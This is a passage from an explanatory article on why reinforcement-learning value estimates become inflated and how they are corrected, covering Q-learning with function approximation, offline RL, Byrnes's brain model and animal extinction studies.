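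Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state the agent can stop or go. Stopping in the first state gives a reward of 0.3 and usually ends the episode, but one time in ten it moves the agent to the fourth state instead. Stopping in any other state ends the episode with no reward. Going from the fourth state gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, while going from any other state gives no reward. An agent that always goes therefore gets a total reward of 2.

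The learner has just two adjustable weights, x and y, and computes its estimates like this:

| State | Estimate for stopping | Estimate for going |
|---|---|---|
| First | y | 0.8x |
| Second | 0 | 0.8x |
| Third | 0 | −x |
| Fourth | y | −x |

The agent can go from the second state only if x is positive and from the third only if x is negative, so it can never earn the 2 by walking the whole row. The best policy it can represent is to stop in the first state and go from the fourth, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

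Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning doesn't find this policy. When the agent chooses each action half the time during training, the weights settle at about x = −0.235 and y = 0.279. The agent then prefers to stop in both the first and fourth states, which earns only 0.3.

One of these estimates stays inflated. Stopping in the fourth state always gives a reward of 0, but its estimate is 0.279. The agent stops there in about 9% of training episodes, and each time the reward is lower than the estimate, so the update lowers the weight that sets it. However, the same weight also sets the estimate for stopping in the first state, which the agent does in half of its episodes and which gives a reward of at least 0.3. These more frequent updates keep raising the weight again.

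The inflation can be much larger if the learner fits the states in reverse order, from the fourth to the first. Fitting the fourth state sets x to −2, which gives an estimate of 2 for going from either the fourth or the third state. To copy this 2 into the second state, the learner has to change x to 2.5. Going from the first state then also gets an estimate of 2, but the estimate for going from the third state drops to −2.5. The agent sets out expecting 2, stops in the third state and earns nothing. Learning from that walk would lower the estimate, but another training pass in the same order would restore it.

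Delusional bias doesn't depend on noise, unlike the bias from taking the highest of several noisy estimates, so more data doesn't remove it. Lu and colleagues point out that every network of fixed size has some combination of choices it can't make. So the problem can occur in any such network, though this doesn't show that it is common in large ones.

Their remedy keeps several candidate values for each action, along with the choices needed to earn each value. The learner discards a value when no single setting of the learner's parameters would make all of those choices. They prove that this removes delusional bias when the values are in a table but the agent can follow only certain policies. For larger problems, they suggest approximations. Actor–critic methods such as SAC avoid part of the problem more simply, because their targets use actions from the current actor, which is a single policy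 whose choices at any one time are compatible.

### When estimates grow without limit

Shared parameters sometimes make estimates diverge, meaning they grow without limit. This can happen when an agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping, and learning from data whose mix of states and actions differs from what its own policy would produce. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad.

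van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. There are two states, no rewards and one weight, w. The first state's estimate is w and the second's is 2w, so both are right only when w = 0. The first state leads to the second, which usually leads back to itself until the episode ends.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. An update in the first state has a TD error of 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, so it raises w by 8%. If the learner updates only this state, w grows tenfold every 30 updates. An update in the second state lowers w by about 4%, so the estimates shrink only if the learner updates the second state more than about twice as often as the first.

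An agent that learns from each of its own steps meets this condition if it usually stays in the second state for several steps. So acting exposes the inflation in this example, and the estimates diverge only if the training data leave out too much of what the agent experiences. The estimates can also diverge downward, becoming more and more negative, if w starts below 0.

To see how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They tested 336 combinations of settings, running each three times per game. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They called it soft divergence when an estimate passed that limit.

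No run diverged without limit. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs that used ordinary Q-learning targets. Estimates often rose above a million early in training but typically fell back below 100 later. In the two-state example, estimates can also grow and then return to 0 if the learner has a second adjustable weight.

The rate of soft divergence depended strongly on the settings, as these results for ordinary Q-learning targets show.

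| Change in the settings | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Use ten steps of reward before the estimate, instead of one | From 94% to 21% |
| Use larger networks instead of small ones | From 53% to 67% |
| Strongly favour transitions with large TD errors, instead of sampling evenly | From 52% to 77% |

The rate also depended on the target. Choosing the action with an older copy of the network, which mainly reduces the bias from taking a maximum, lowered the rate from 61% to 33%. Double DQN, which uses the older copy to evaluate the action, lowered it to about 10%. Evaluating with an older copy helps because an update to the current network doesn't immediately raise its own target. In the two-state example, an older copy only slows divergence, because the learner eventually copies the larger weight into it.

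Most of this inflation was temporary. But the test detects only very large errors, so it would miss an estimate of 90 for a state worth 5, and the runs lasted only about 20 million frames. In the 2016 Double DQN study, DQN's estimates were still too high after ten times as much play. Both results are consistent with learning usually bringing estimates back from impossible levels but leaving a smaller bias.

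Runs with soft divergence tended to play worse. But some Q-learning runs with estimates of around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because their estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

### A loop that starts with a real reward

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes another way for shared parameters to inflate estimates, which it calls a self-reinforcing trap. The paper's network processes each game image in shared layers and then has a separate output for each action. Consecutive images often look alike, so raising the estimate for an action in one state also raises the estimate for the same action in the next state.

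Suppose the agent fires and receives a reward of 1. The update raises the estimated value of firing both now and in the next state. Firing may then become the highest-rated action in the next state, which raises the target for firing now. Each repetition of the update raises both estimates further.

If the learner replays only this transition and the network doesn't distinguish between the two states, the estimate follows the rule Q ← r + γQ. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, it goes from 0 to 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and approaches r/(1 − γ) = 10, so the inflation is large but bounded. A value of 10 would be correct if firing gave a reward of 1 at every step forever.

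Chen and colleagues looked for the loop in the Atari game Alien. They counted how often the highest-rated action in the next state was the one the agent had just taken. With 18 actions and batches of 32 transitions, chance would give about 1.8 matches per batch, and the count stayed well above that. This is weak evidence, because a good player of a maze game often keeps moving in the same direction. The count also included transitions without a reward, where the loop shouldn't occur.

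The derivation also leaves out what happens when the agent acts on the inflated estimate. A greedy agent that overrates firing in the next state will fire there and find that it pays nothing. Suppose this ends the episode, and the learner then replays the rewarded and unrewarded transitions equally often. If the two states still share one estimate, V, it settles where the two TD errors cancel:

(1 + 0.9V − V) + (0 − V) = 0

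This gives V = 0.91 instead of 10. The second state's estimate is still 0.91 too high because the network can't distinguish that state from the first, but the loop has almost no effect. If the learner replays the rewarded transition nine times as often as the unrewarded one, V settles at about 4.7. The trap should therefore be most serious when an agent reuses old experience many times before collecting more.

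Chen and colleagues' remedies partly extend existing ones. Current deep Q-learning methods use older network copies and paired critics, and often combine many networks. Chen and colleagues also combine many networks, and they apply the idea of Double Q-learning across the whole group. To break the loop, they add a rule that the target can't use the same action again after a rewarded step. This rule could make estimates too low in games where repeating the action is best.

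On Atari-100K, a set of 26 games with only 100,000 steps of play allowed per game, the full method had a median score of 1.045, on a scale where a human scores 1. BBF, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, had a median of 0.917. The average of the middle half of the scores was 1.070 for the full method and 1.045 for BBF, but BBF had the higher overall mean, at 2.247 to 1.799. The full method also reduced noise in the estimates and reset parts of the network when a few parameters grew too large, so these scores don't isolate the trap's contribution.

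The method also caps each target using discounted returns from the agent's greedy play. This compares estimates with rewards the agent has received, which bootstrapping alone doesn't do. The cap doesn't remove all inflation, because it is set to the highest return found along each stretch of play. Where outcomes vary, a lucky result can leave the cap above the true value.

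## Does the absence of reward count as feedback?

An agent waiting in an overrated state usually gets a reward of 0 at each step, rather than one large negative prediction error. Whether these zeros lower its estimate depends on the discount factor and on whether the learner treats a missing reward as a 0.

A room that leads back to itself and never gives a reward has a true value of 0, so any positive estimate V is all inflation. This is the worst case from the correction proof, where each update multiplies the excess by 1 − α(1 − γ). The table shows how long the estimate takes to halve when α = 0.1.

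| What happens | Target | Updates needed to halve the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0, and the episode ends | 0 | 7 |
| Reward of 0, and the same room again, γ = 0.9 | 0.9V | 69 |
| Reward of 0, and the same room again, γ = 0.99 | 0.99V | 693 |
| Reward of 0, and the same room again, γ = 1 | V | Never |
| No verdict, so the learner makes no update | None | Never |

With discounting, the absence of reward can count as evidence that a value estimate is too high. If γ = 0.9, an estimate of 5 is right only if some reward arrives now or the next state is worth more than 5. In this room, there is no reward and the next state is also valued at 5, so the TD error is 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. If γ = 1, an estimate of 5 is a forecast that rewards will eventually total 5, at no particular time, so no finite wait contradicts it.

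The last row of the table differs because the learner has no data. Suppose the corridor's door always gives a reward of 1, but half the reward records get lost before they reach the learner. If the learner's program fills each gap with a 0, the third room's estimate settles around 0.5. If the program skips those updates, the estimate still reaches 1, after about twice as many walks. But skipping can also cause inflation. If the door really gives a reward only half the time, and the program treats every exit without a reward as a lost record, the learner trains only on successes. Its estimate then rises to 1 and stays there, although the true value is 0.5.

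### Free loops without discounting

The earlier proof that no error can sustain itself assumes that γ is below 1. Setting γ to 1 is harmless in the corridor, because every walk ends at the door. But an error can sustain itself when γ is 1 and the agent can go round a loop without any reward or penalty.

*An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, gives conditions under which an undiscounted problem has a single solution. The agent incurs a cost, or negative reward, for each move and tries to reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost. A policy is called proper if it is certain to reach the destination eventually from every state. For problems with finitely many actions, the paper assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from some starting state. The Bellman equation for the best policy then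 has exactly one solution, and repeatedly updating every state's estimate converges to it from any starting estimates. On an ordinary road map, the assumptions mean that every place has a route to the destination and every loop that misses the destination has a positive length.

They also give an example with a loop of zero length. Translated into rewards, the agent can leave the first of two rooms for a reward of 1, or walk to the second room and back for nothing. The best achievable values therefore satisfy

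V(first) = max{1, V(second)} and V(second) = V(first)

Both rooms are worth 1, but the equations also hold if both estimates are 5, or any other number above 1. No solution is below 1, because the exit's reward raises any lower estimate. When the estimates are above 1, the exit's reward doesn't affect the maximum.

Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, reduce the problem to a single state, where the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave. If leaving gives a reward of 1, the update for the best achievable value is V ← max{V, 1}. An estimate that starts at 0.2 rises to 1 after one update, but one that starts at 5 stays at 5 however many updates follow.

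A greedy Q-learner that values staying at 5 and leaving at 1 would stay in this room forever and receive no reward. Making it try leaving from time to time doesn't correct the estimate, because leaving gives exactly the expected reward of 1 and staying has a TD error of 0 + 5 − 5 = 0. The inflation therefore lasts in a table with no noise, even when the agent keeps trying both actions.

This depends on the update taking the maximum over actions, though. An agent that leaves the state on a tenth of its visits might instead estimate the value of its own behaviour, not the best possible behaviour. Its estimate then stops moving only when V = 0.9V + 0.1, which means V = 1. Any excess shrinks exactly as fast as it would with a discount factor of 0.9, halving every 69 visits when α = 0.1.

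A small penalty for every action also removes the false solutions. Bertsekas and Yu use such a penalty in their proofs and let it shrink toward zero. If the penalty for staying is 0.01, the equation becomes V = max{V − 0.01, 1}, and its only solution is V = 1. Correction can still be slow. A Q-learner with α = 0.1 lowers its estimate by 0.001 per stay, so it needs 4,000 stays to bring an estimate of 5 down to 1.

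Knowing the highest possible total also protects against inflated estimates. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) studies problems in which no move earns a positive reward, so no true value can exceed 0. If the learner also keeps its estimates at or below 0, no solution of the Bellman equation is inflated above the best achievable value. There can still be several solutions. If leaving the single room gives a reward of −1 and staying gives 0, the best value is 0, but an estimate of −0.5 also satisfies the equation. The solution that repeated updating reaches can depend on where the estimates start.

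### Byrnes's long-term predictor

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, has proposed a model of the brain in which a missing reward usually provides no feedback, rather than counting as a reward of zero. He leaves out discounting for simplicity, so the undiscounted loop is the closest comparison.

The model starts with a short-term predictor. This circuit receives the current context (what the animal is sensing, thinking and planning) and learns to output the signal that a supervisor will send it, say, 0.3 seconds later. In Byrnes's main illustration, the output sets how fast the body makes digestive enzymes.

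Innate circuitry controls what the supervisor sends, using a two-way switch. The switch is usually in "defer-to-predictor mode", in which the circuitry passes the predictor's output on to the body and also sends it back to the predictor as the right answer. If the context doesn't change, the output doesn't change either, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing, whatever the output is.

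In "override mode", the innate circuitry sends its own signal. This signal increases enzyme production if the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, and stops production if the body has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come. These overrides serve as ground truth for the predictor, which adjusts until the upward and downward corrections cancel on average. Its output is then roughly the expected value of the next override. When the context changes without an override, the predictor's new output becomes the target for its old one, as in TD learning.

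Corrections in the corridor move back one room per walk, but Byrnes's predictor can learn much faster. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is part of the context both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite, so an override at the first bite also changes the predictor's output on the next bus ride.

Byrnes thinks the brain has many such circuits, and that one of them acts as a critic. Suppose a person feels cold and decides to fetch a sweater from upstairs. For the 30 seconds on the stairs, nothing confirms that this is a good plan, so the innate circuitry uses the predictor's favourable estimate, and the person keeps climbing. When the person puts the sweater on, the comfort overrides that estimate.

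Byrnes calls the usual TD target, which adds the reward to the next estimate, "summation". He calls his own arrangement a "switch" because his circuit uses either the override or the estimate, not both. A summation learner estimates the total of all future rewards, while a switch learner estimates only the next override. In Go, where the only reward is +1 or −1 at the end, both learn the same values, but every earlier move has a reward of 0 under summation and no reward signal under the switch.

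The two models treat a zero very differently. Suppose the context doesn't change and the estimate is 5. In the switch model, an override of 0 produces an error of −5, while the absence of an override produces no error. In the summation model, both events produce the same error, which is −0.5 if γ = 0.9 and 0 if γ = 1. An inflated estimate in the switch model therefore lasts until the next override, then falls quickly.

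Byrnes believes the brain is much closer to the switch than to summation, though probably not exactly like either. He points out that 40 seconds of pain from a stubbed toe doesn't seem twice as bad as 20 seconds, and that five minutes later he wouldn't remember which it had been. This is weak evidence, since what people remember about pain may differ from how it changed their value estimates. He also accepts that summation could give the same result if the reward depended on the value estimate.

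Byrnes adds a case in which the brain should make no update even though the estimate has changed. Someone doing maths homework considers taking the square root of both sides, and 0.2 seconds later a phone alarm reminds them of an appointment. Their feelings about the appointment are no evidence about whether taking the square root was a good idea, so Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero. This would also let people leave a half-finished plan and return to it later without having lowered their estimate of its value.

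### The ladder, and what commenters objected to

Byrnes's example of an unchanging context comes from *Feeling Great*, a book by the psychiatrist David Burns. In high school, Burns wanted to join the stage crew for a play but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes. Then the fear suddenly disappeared, and he went on to enjoy working near the ceiling.

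On Byrnes's reading, the context at the top of the ladder stayed the same, so Burns's fear predictors kept giving the same output and getting it back as the right answer. Eventually his brainstem overrode them, because the body can't go on burning energy when nothing is happening. The override created the errors that retrained the predictors.

A discounted TD learner would have calmed down gradually. If it updated every 0.3 seconds with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, its fear would have halved about every three and a half minutes. Burns's account fits an override better, but it is only one person's memory from his schooldays. The model also doesn't specify how long the brainstem waits, so it could fit a cure after two minutes or after an hour. Byrnes made a more testable suggestion in reply to a commenter. He would be less confident of a lasting cure if Burns had left the ladder the instant he felt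 calm, because the connections in Burns's brain may need several seconds of calm at the top to change.

Other commenters asked how much the model leaves undetermined. One pointed out that any steady output counts as correct while the circuit defers to the predictor, and asked why the predictor should then start forecasting the override early instead of outputting something arbitrary until the override is close. Byrnes replied that every change in the output is an error, because the later output is the target for the earlier one. Over many repetitions, this pushes the predictor toward one steady output that matches the override. His answer depends on overrides continuing to arrive, because without them a steady output that is far too high also produces no error.

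Another commenter noticed that the error is also zero if the output goes up and down in a cycle of exactly 0.3 seconds, because it then always equals its own value 0.3 seconds later. Byrnes agreed, but he doubted that a brain would get into this state. The predictor computes its output from the context, so a constant context gives a constant output unless the connections themselves are changing, and he thought they would change too slowly for that. The commenter answered that neurons can fire rhythmically with constant input. They also argued that if overrides are rare, the circuit has to learn quickly from each one, and suggested that epileptic seizures might be oscillations of this kind. Byrnes said he couldn't see how the predictor would learn a rhythm that wasn't in its data. He also noted that goosebumps don't flicker on and off several times a second, and that seizures can begin in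 brain areas that he doesn't think make these predictions. Who is right matters little for inflation, because an oscillating output can have any average, just as a steady one can have any level.

Another objection was that overrides depend on the predictions. The order to stop making enzymes comes only if the body has been making too many, so a predictor whose output is correctly low will next receive an order to make more. The output would then not be a forecast of the next override. Byrnes thought this might be important but wasn't convinced. If the objection is right, durable inflation is less likely wherever innate circuitry can detect the excess, because the inflated output itself would trigger the correction.

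Byrnes calls the circuit a toy model and says he has worked through it in his head but has not simulated it. A simulation could settle some of the argument about oscillations, but it would not show whether the brain works this way.

### What animals do when rewards stop

Experimenters can test how animals treat missing rewards by training them to expect a reward and then withholding it, a procedure psychologists call extinction. The animals usually stop responding, so their brains must treat at least some missing rewards as feedback.

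Plain TD learning predicts that an animal will keep responding longer after food stops if it was rewarded every time than if it was rewarded only some of the time. If one animal gets food after every tone and another after a random half of the tones, with a reward of 1, their estimates for the tone settle around 1 and 0.5. Once the food stops, each tone is a short episode that ends with a reward of 0, so with α = 0.1 the estimate falls by a tenth of its current value each time. If an animal stops responding when its estimate falls below 0.1, the first animal stops after 22 tones and the second after 16.

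Animals usually keep responding longer after reward stops if it had been intermittent rather than continuous, a result called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Affective–associative two-process theory* traces the study of this effect to the 1940s and 1950s, and *Avian Emotions* reports that it occurs under a wide range of conditions and in many species, including birds.

Toads are an exception. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* describes toads that learned to cross a runway to reach a pool of water. After the water was gone, toads that had found it on every trial kept running longer than those that had found it on only some. This matches the calculation above, although the paper attributes the difference to habits that grow stronger with each reward.

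The partial reinforcement effect may also depend partly on how often rewards come per second of signal, not only on the proportion of trials rewarded. A 24-second signal that always ends in food and a 12-second signal that ends in food half the time both give one reward per 24 seconds of signal. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* found no partial reinforcement effect in two experiments with mice. According to the paper, earlier mouse studies that found the effect did not control for reward rate. Another study controlled for it and reported the effect, but its two groups were responding at different levels before extinction began, which makes their rates of extinction hard to compare.

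One long-standing explanation is that animals respond to the number of expected rewards they have missed. An animal that was rewarded on every tone misses ten expected rewards over ten unrewarded tones, while an animal that was rewarded on half the tones takes twenty to miss as many.

A second explanation is that when trials follow one another closely, the animal remembers whether the last one was rewarded, and this memory forms part of the state it responds to. An animal rewarded intermittently has often received a reward just after an unrewarded trial, so it has learned to keep responding after one. An animal that has always been rewarded has no such experience, and so no reason to expect a reward after an unrewarded trial. A TD learner can reproduce this if it keeps separate value estimates for the tone after a rewarded trial and the tone after an unrewarded one. Redish and colleagues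 showed something similar with a reinforcement-learning agent whose states depended on the time since its last reward. But rats also show the effect when trials are far apart, so short-lived memories of the last trial can't explain all of it.

### Inferring that something has changed

In a more general account, the animal infers hidden causes, the unseen conditions that determine which events go together. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* attributes the partial reinforcement effect to a shift in the learner's beliefs about these conditions.

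For example, an animal might think there is a 1% chance that someone has turned the food off. If food used to follow 95% of tones, a tone without food is 20 times as likely with the food off as with it on, and two in a row raise the probability that it is off to about 80%. If food used to follow only half the tones, a tone without food is weaker evidence. Each one doubles the odds that the food is off, and it takes seven in a row to raise the probability above one half.

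*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* explains that, in this account, the learner keeps a separate value for each hidden cause. If it decides that a new cause is at work, it learns a value of 0 for that cause and leaves the old value nearly unchanged. It may also divide its belief between the two causes. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.2 to the new cause, with a value of 0, and 0.8 to the old cause, with a value of 1, its overall expectation is 0.8.

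Plain TD learning has no such store of old values, so it struggles to explain why extinguished responses often come back. Fear of a tone that used to precede a shock can return after a few weeks, or after a single further shock. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, reasoned that rats infer a new cause when the shocks stop abruptly. If the shocks gradually became rarer instead, the rats might assign every trial to the old cause and so correct the old expectation.

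They first paired a tone with a shock three times. A day later, each rat heard 24 more tones. One group received no shocks, and each rat in the other two groups received five. The "gradual" group received them on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks grew rarer. The "reverse" group received them on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks grew more frequent. The last nine tones were free of shocks for every rat. In the first experiment, the rats were tested again after 30 days. In the second, a new set of rats received two shocks without a tone the day after extinction and were tested a day later. The table shows the percentage of each tone that the rats spent frozen in fear.

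| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction (second experiment) | After two extra shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The second experiment is more persuasive. Freezing rose by 41 percentage points in the group without shocks and by 33 in the reverse group, but by only 6 in the gradual group. The gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks, so that number can't explain the difference between them. But the evidence has limits. The groups had only 8 to 12 rats. The gradual group also ended extinction with more fear than the group without shocks, which exaggerates the contrast in how much fear returned. In the first experiment, fear in the group without shocks rose by only 4 points in a month. And an earlier study that gradually weakened an unpleasant stimulus,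 instead of making it rarer, found that rabbits' responses recovered.

Gershman and colleagues cite similar results with rewards, in which tapering off the rewards slowed later relearning. They also predict that intermittent shocks during the original training make fear less likely to return, if the animal then attributes training and extinction to a single cause. By the same reasoning, an animal that persists longer after intermittent reward may eventually correct its old estimate more thoroughly than one that gives up at once.

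An abrupt end to rewards can therefore protect a high estimate, because the animal learns about the unrewarded trials separately. The protected estimate applies only when the old cause is at work and may be right if the rewards return, so it isn't necessarily inflated. It misleads the animal when something makes the old cause seem active again, as the two extra shocks apparently did for the rats. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, the old association also becomes open to change at that point, so a tone without a shock can then begin to correct it.

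## What happens when the agent never sees the evidence against its estimate?

Suppose a Q-learner trains on a fixed set of records from a state A. In every record, the agent chose to stay, received a reward of 0, and remained in A. The agent could also have jumped, but no record includes a jump, and the learner's initial estimate for jumping is 10. With γ = 0.9, the target for staying is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state. The estimate for staying therefore settles at 9, after which every record has a TD error of 0.

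The same thing happens with any positive number in place of 10. If the estimate for jumping is X, the estimate for staying settles at 0.9X, and no record contradicts it. This inflation is durable because it persists however many times the learner replays the records and makes every update they allow. The proof that an error can't sustain itself does not apply here, because it assumes the learner updates every entry.

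In the slot-machine example, the arm that the greedy agent abandoned also stayed overrated, but its estimate was too low to affect the agent's choices. Here the untried action has the highest estimate, which keeps the estimate for staying high too.

Both estimates start to fall once the agent actually jumps. Suppose jumping gives no reward and ends the episode, so both actions have a true value of 0. With α = 0.5, the first jump lowers the estimate for jumping from 10 to 5. Staying now has the highest estimate, so the target for staying becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and each stay lowers the estimate for staying by 5%. After 12 stays it is about 4.9. A greedy agent then jumps again, which lowers the estimate for jumping to 2.5, and both estimates keep falling toward 0.

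*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves a general version of this for learners that store their estimates in a table. Q-learning on fixed data converges to the correct values for a different environment, in which transitions occur as often as they do in the data and every untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial estimate. The learner in the example therefore ends up with the same estimates it would have if jumping gave a reward of 10.

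### Small errors on the data, large errors in value

The Bellman error of an estimate is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which is the average TD error apart from its sign. Designers can compute it from data, whereas they usually can't observe true values, so it is tempting to treat a small Bellman error as a sign of accurate estimates. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why this can fail. Write Δ for the value error, the estimate minus the true value. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values gives

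Bellman error = Δ(now) − γ × average Δ(next)

Errors in the same direction therefore partly cancel. With γ = 0.99, adding 100 to every estimate produces a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. Estimates that are randomly too high or too low by 1 have a Bellman error of about the same size, although their errors are a hundred times smaller.

A Bellman error of exactly 0 guarantees correct values only if the data include every state and action that the policy will reach. If even one is missing, infinitely many wrong sets of estimates can fit the data exactly, as in the jumping example.

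Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. They took a trained expert policy, gathered data with increasingly noisy versions of it, and tried two methods of estimating the original policy's value from that data. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to shrink the gap between them. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed during each update, as ordinary TD learning does. The table shows the results for the humanoid robot, with value error as a fraction of the average true value.

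| Noise in the recorded behaviour | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, residual minimisation had almost no Bellman error, but its estimates were off by 63%. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error thousands of times larger, but its estimates were off by only 10%. It also had the lower value error on every other noisy dataset, though sometimes by a much smaller margin. The simulated environments were deterministic, so a well-known flaw of residual minimisation in random environments can't explain these results. The value errors are absolute, so we can't tell how much of the error was inflation.

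Fitted Q-evaluation did better because it cannot adjust a target to suit the data. It must rely on the network's estimates being reasonable for actions missing from the data.

### How a network fills the gaps

In a table, an untried action keeps its initial estimate, but a neural network computes an estimate from what it has learned about other actions. Fujimoto and colleagues called the resulting mistake extrapolation error in their 2018 paper. The error can be positive or negative, but an agent that prefers the highest estimate will favor the actions with the most positive errors, as in the earlier example of ten noisy actions.

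In one set of experiments, an actor–critic agent was trained on a simulated hopping robot using three fixed datasets. One contained a million varied steps from another agent's noisy training. Another was the stream of data that a second agent was learning from at the same time. The third contained a million steps from an expert. In all three cases the agent performed much worse than the one that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With the expert's data, it soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, and because it couldn't try them, it couldn't find out whether its estimates were right. The Atari tests in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gave similar results, and the best-performing methods in those tests also had stable value estimates.

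These estimates grew, whereas the one in the jumping example only kept its initial error. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) attribute this growth to self-excitation, in which raising an estimate toward its target raises the target even more.

Take a single record x, and let x* be the next state together with the action the learner rates highest there. Let k(x, x) measure how strongly a training step on x changes the estimate for x, and k(x*, x) how strongly the same step changes the estimate for x*. For small steps with learning rate α, each update multiplies the TD error by

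1 + α[γk(x*, x) − k(x, x)]

The error shrinks if the bracket is negative and grows if it is positive. In the earlier example with estimates of w and 2w, k(x, x) is 1 and k(x*, x) is 2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.08, which matches the 8% growth per update found earlier. For a whole dataset, the bracket becomes a matrix, and the estimates diverge if its largest eigenvalue (the fastest rate of growth in any direction) is positive.

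This happens easily because a standard network's output changes almost linearly far from its data. In one small network that Yue and colleagues examined, raising the estimate at (0.1, 0.2) raised the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. As the estimates diverged, the highest-rated actions moved to the edge of the allowed range, where this effect is strongest.

The theory also predicted when training would break down. For a two-layer network, a line fitted to steps 450 to 500 predicted that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and they did. The analysis assumes that the highest-rated actions eventually stop changing, which Yue and colleagues observed but could not explain. It also leaves out the slowly updated network copies that most agents use for their targets.

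One remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer of the network so that extreme inputs no longer produce extreme outputs. In tests on nine simulated movement tasks with only 1% of the usual data, every method tested diverged without it, including methods designed to keep estimates low. Adding it raised one method's total score from 50 to 300. With the full data, it made little difference. Layer normalisation stops the runaway growth, but it provides no evidence about untried actions, so an estimate can still settle at a wrong value.

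### Learning from another agent's mistakes

Fixed datasets differ from ordinary experience in that they may be small, they don't change as the learner improves, and the learner's choices don't affect them. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these factors with an experiment modelled on a 1963 study of vision. In that study, two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement producing it developed normal vision.

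In the "tandem" version, two Double DQN agents learn to play an Atari game. Both train on the experience that the active agent gathers by playing, with the same records in the same order. They differ only in their random initial weights. The data are good enough to learn from, since the active agent learns from them, but the passive agent generally played far worse. Averaged over 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states after 100 million steps.

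The active agent rarely takes actions it rates poorly, so the data contain little about them. If the passive agent overrates one of these actions, it will choose that action when tested, but its training data will seldom include the result. The active agent also overrates some actions, but it then takes them and trains on what happened.

In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training. To test whether bootstrapping was responsible, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on targets computed by the active agent. Its estimates were then no higher than the active agent's, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore amplified the overestimation but did not cause most of the poor play.

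In a stricter version, the experimenters froze a copy of a trained agent, let the copy keep playing, and trained the original on the copy's experience. Although the two networks were identical at the start, the learner's performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the learner only predicted the returns the frozen copy received, with no bootstrapping and no maximum over actions. The learner's predictions were wrong for actions the copy seldom took, though accurate for its usual ones.

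Training longer on the same data made the passive agent worse, and storing more of the active agent's past experience mostly delayed the failure. Drawing 10% to 20% of each training batch from the passive agent's own play narrowed the gap between the two agents substantially, and an even mixture closed it. The mixed data were also more varied, which might explain some of the benefit, but storing more experience helped little, which suggests that variety alone is not enough. To correct its estimates, an agent needs data about the actions it overrates, and the easiest way to get that data is to take those actions.

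### When a planner gathers the data

An agent can also miss this evidence even when it gathers all its own data. TD-MPC2, a method for controlling simulated robots, has a critic and an actor, but a planner usually chooses the action. The planner tries out many short action sequences in a learned model, adds the critic's estimate at the end of each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. The critic's targets, however, assume that the actor will choose the next action.

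The jumping example shows how this can preserve an inflated estimate. Suppose the actor prefers jumping, which the critic values at 10, and the planner looks one step ahead with a correct model. The model predicts that jumping gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, so the planner values it at 0. It predicts that staying gives a reward of 0 and returns the agent to A, where the actor would choose jumping and the critic values that choice at 10, so the planner values staying at 9. The agent therefore always stays and never makes the jump that would correct the estimate, whereas a greedy agent without a planner would jump at once. The critic keeps using the 10 in its targets.

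*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang et al., 2025) measured this inflation by comparing TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the actor chose the actions.

| Task | Adjustable controls | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
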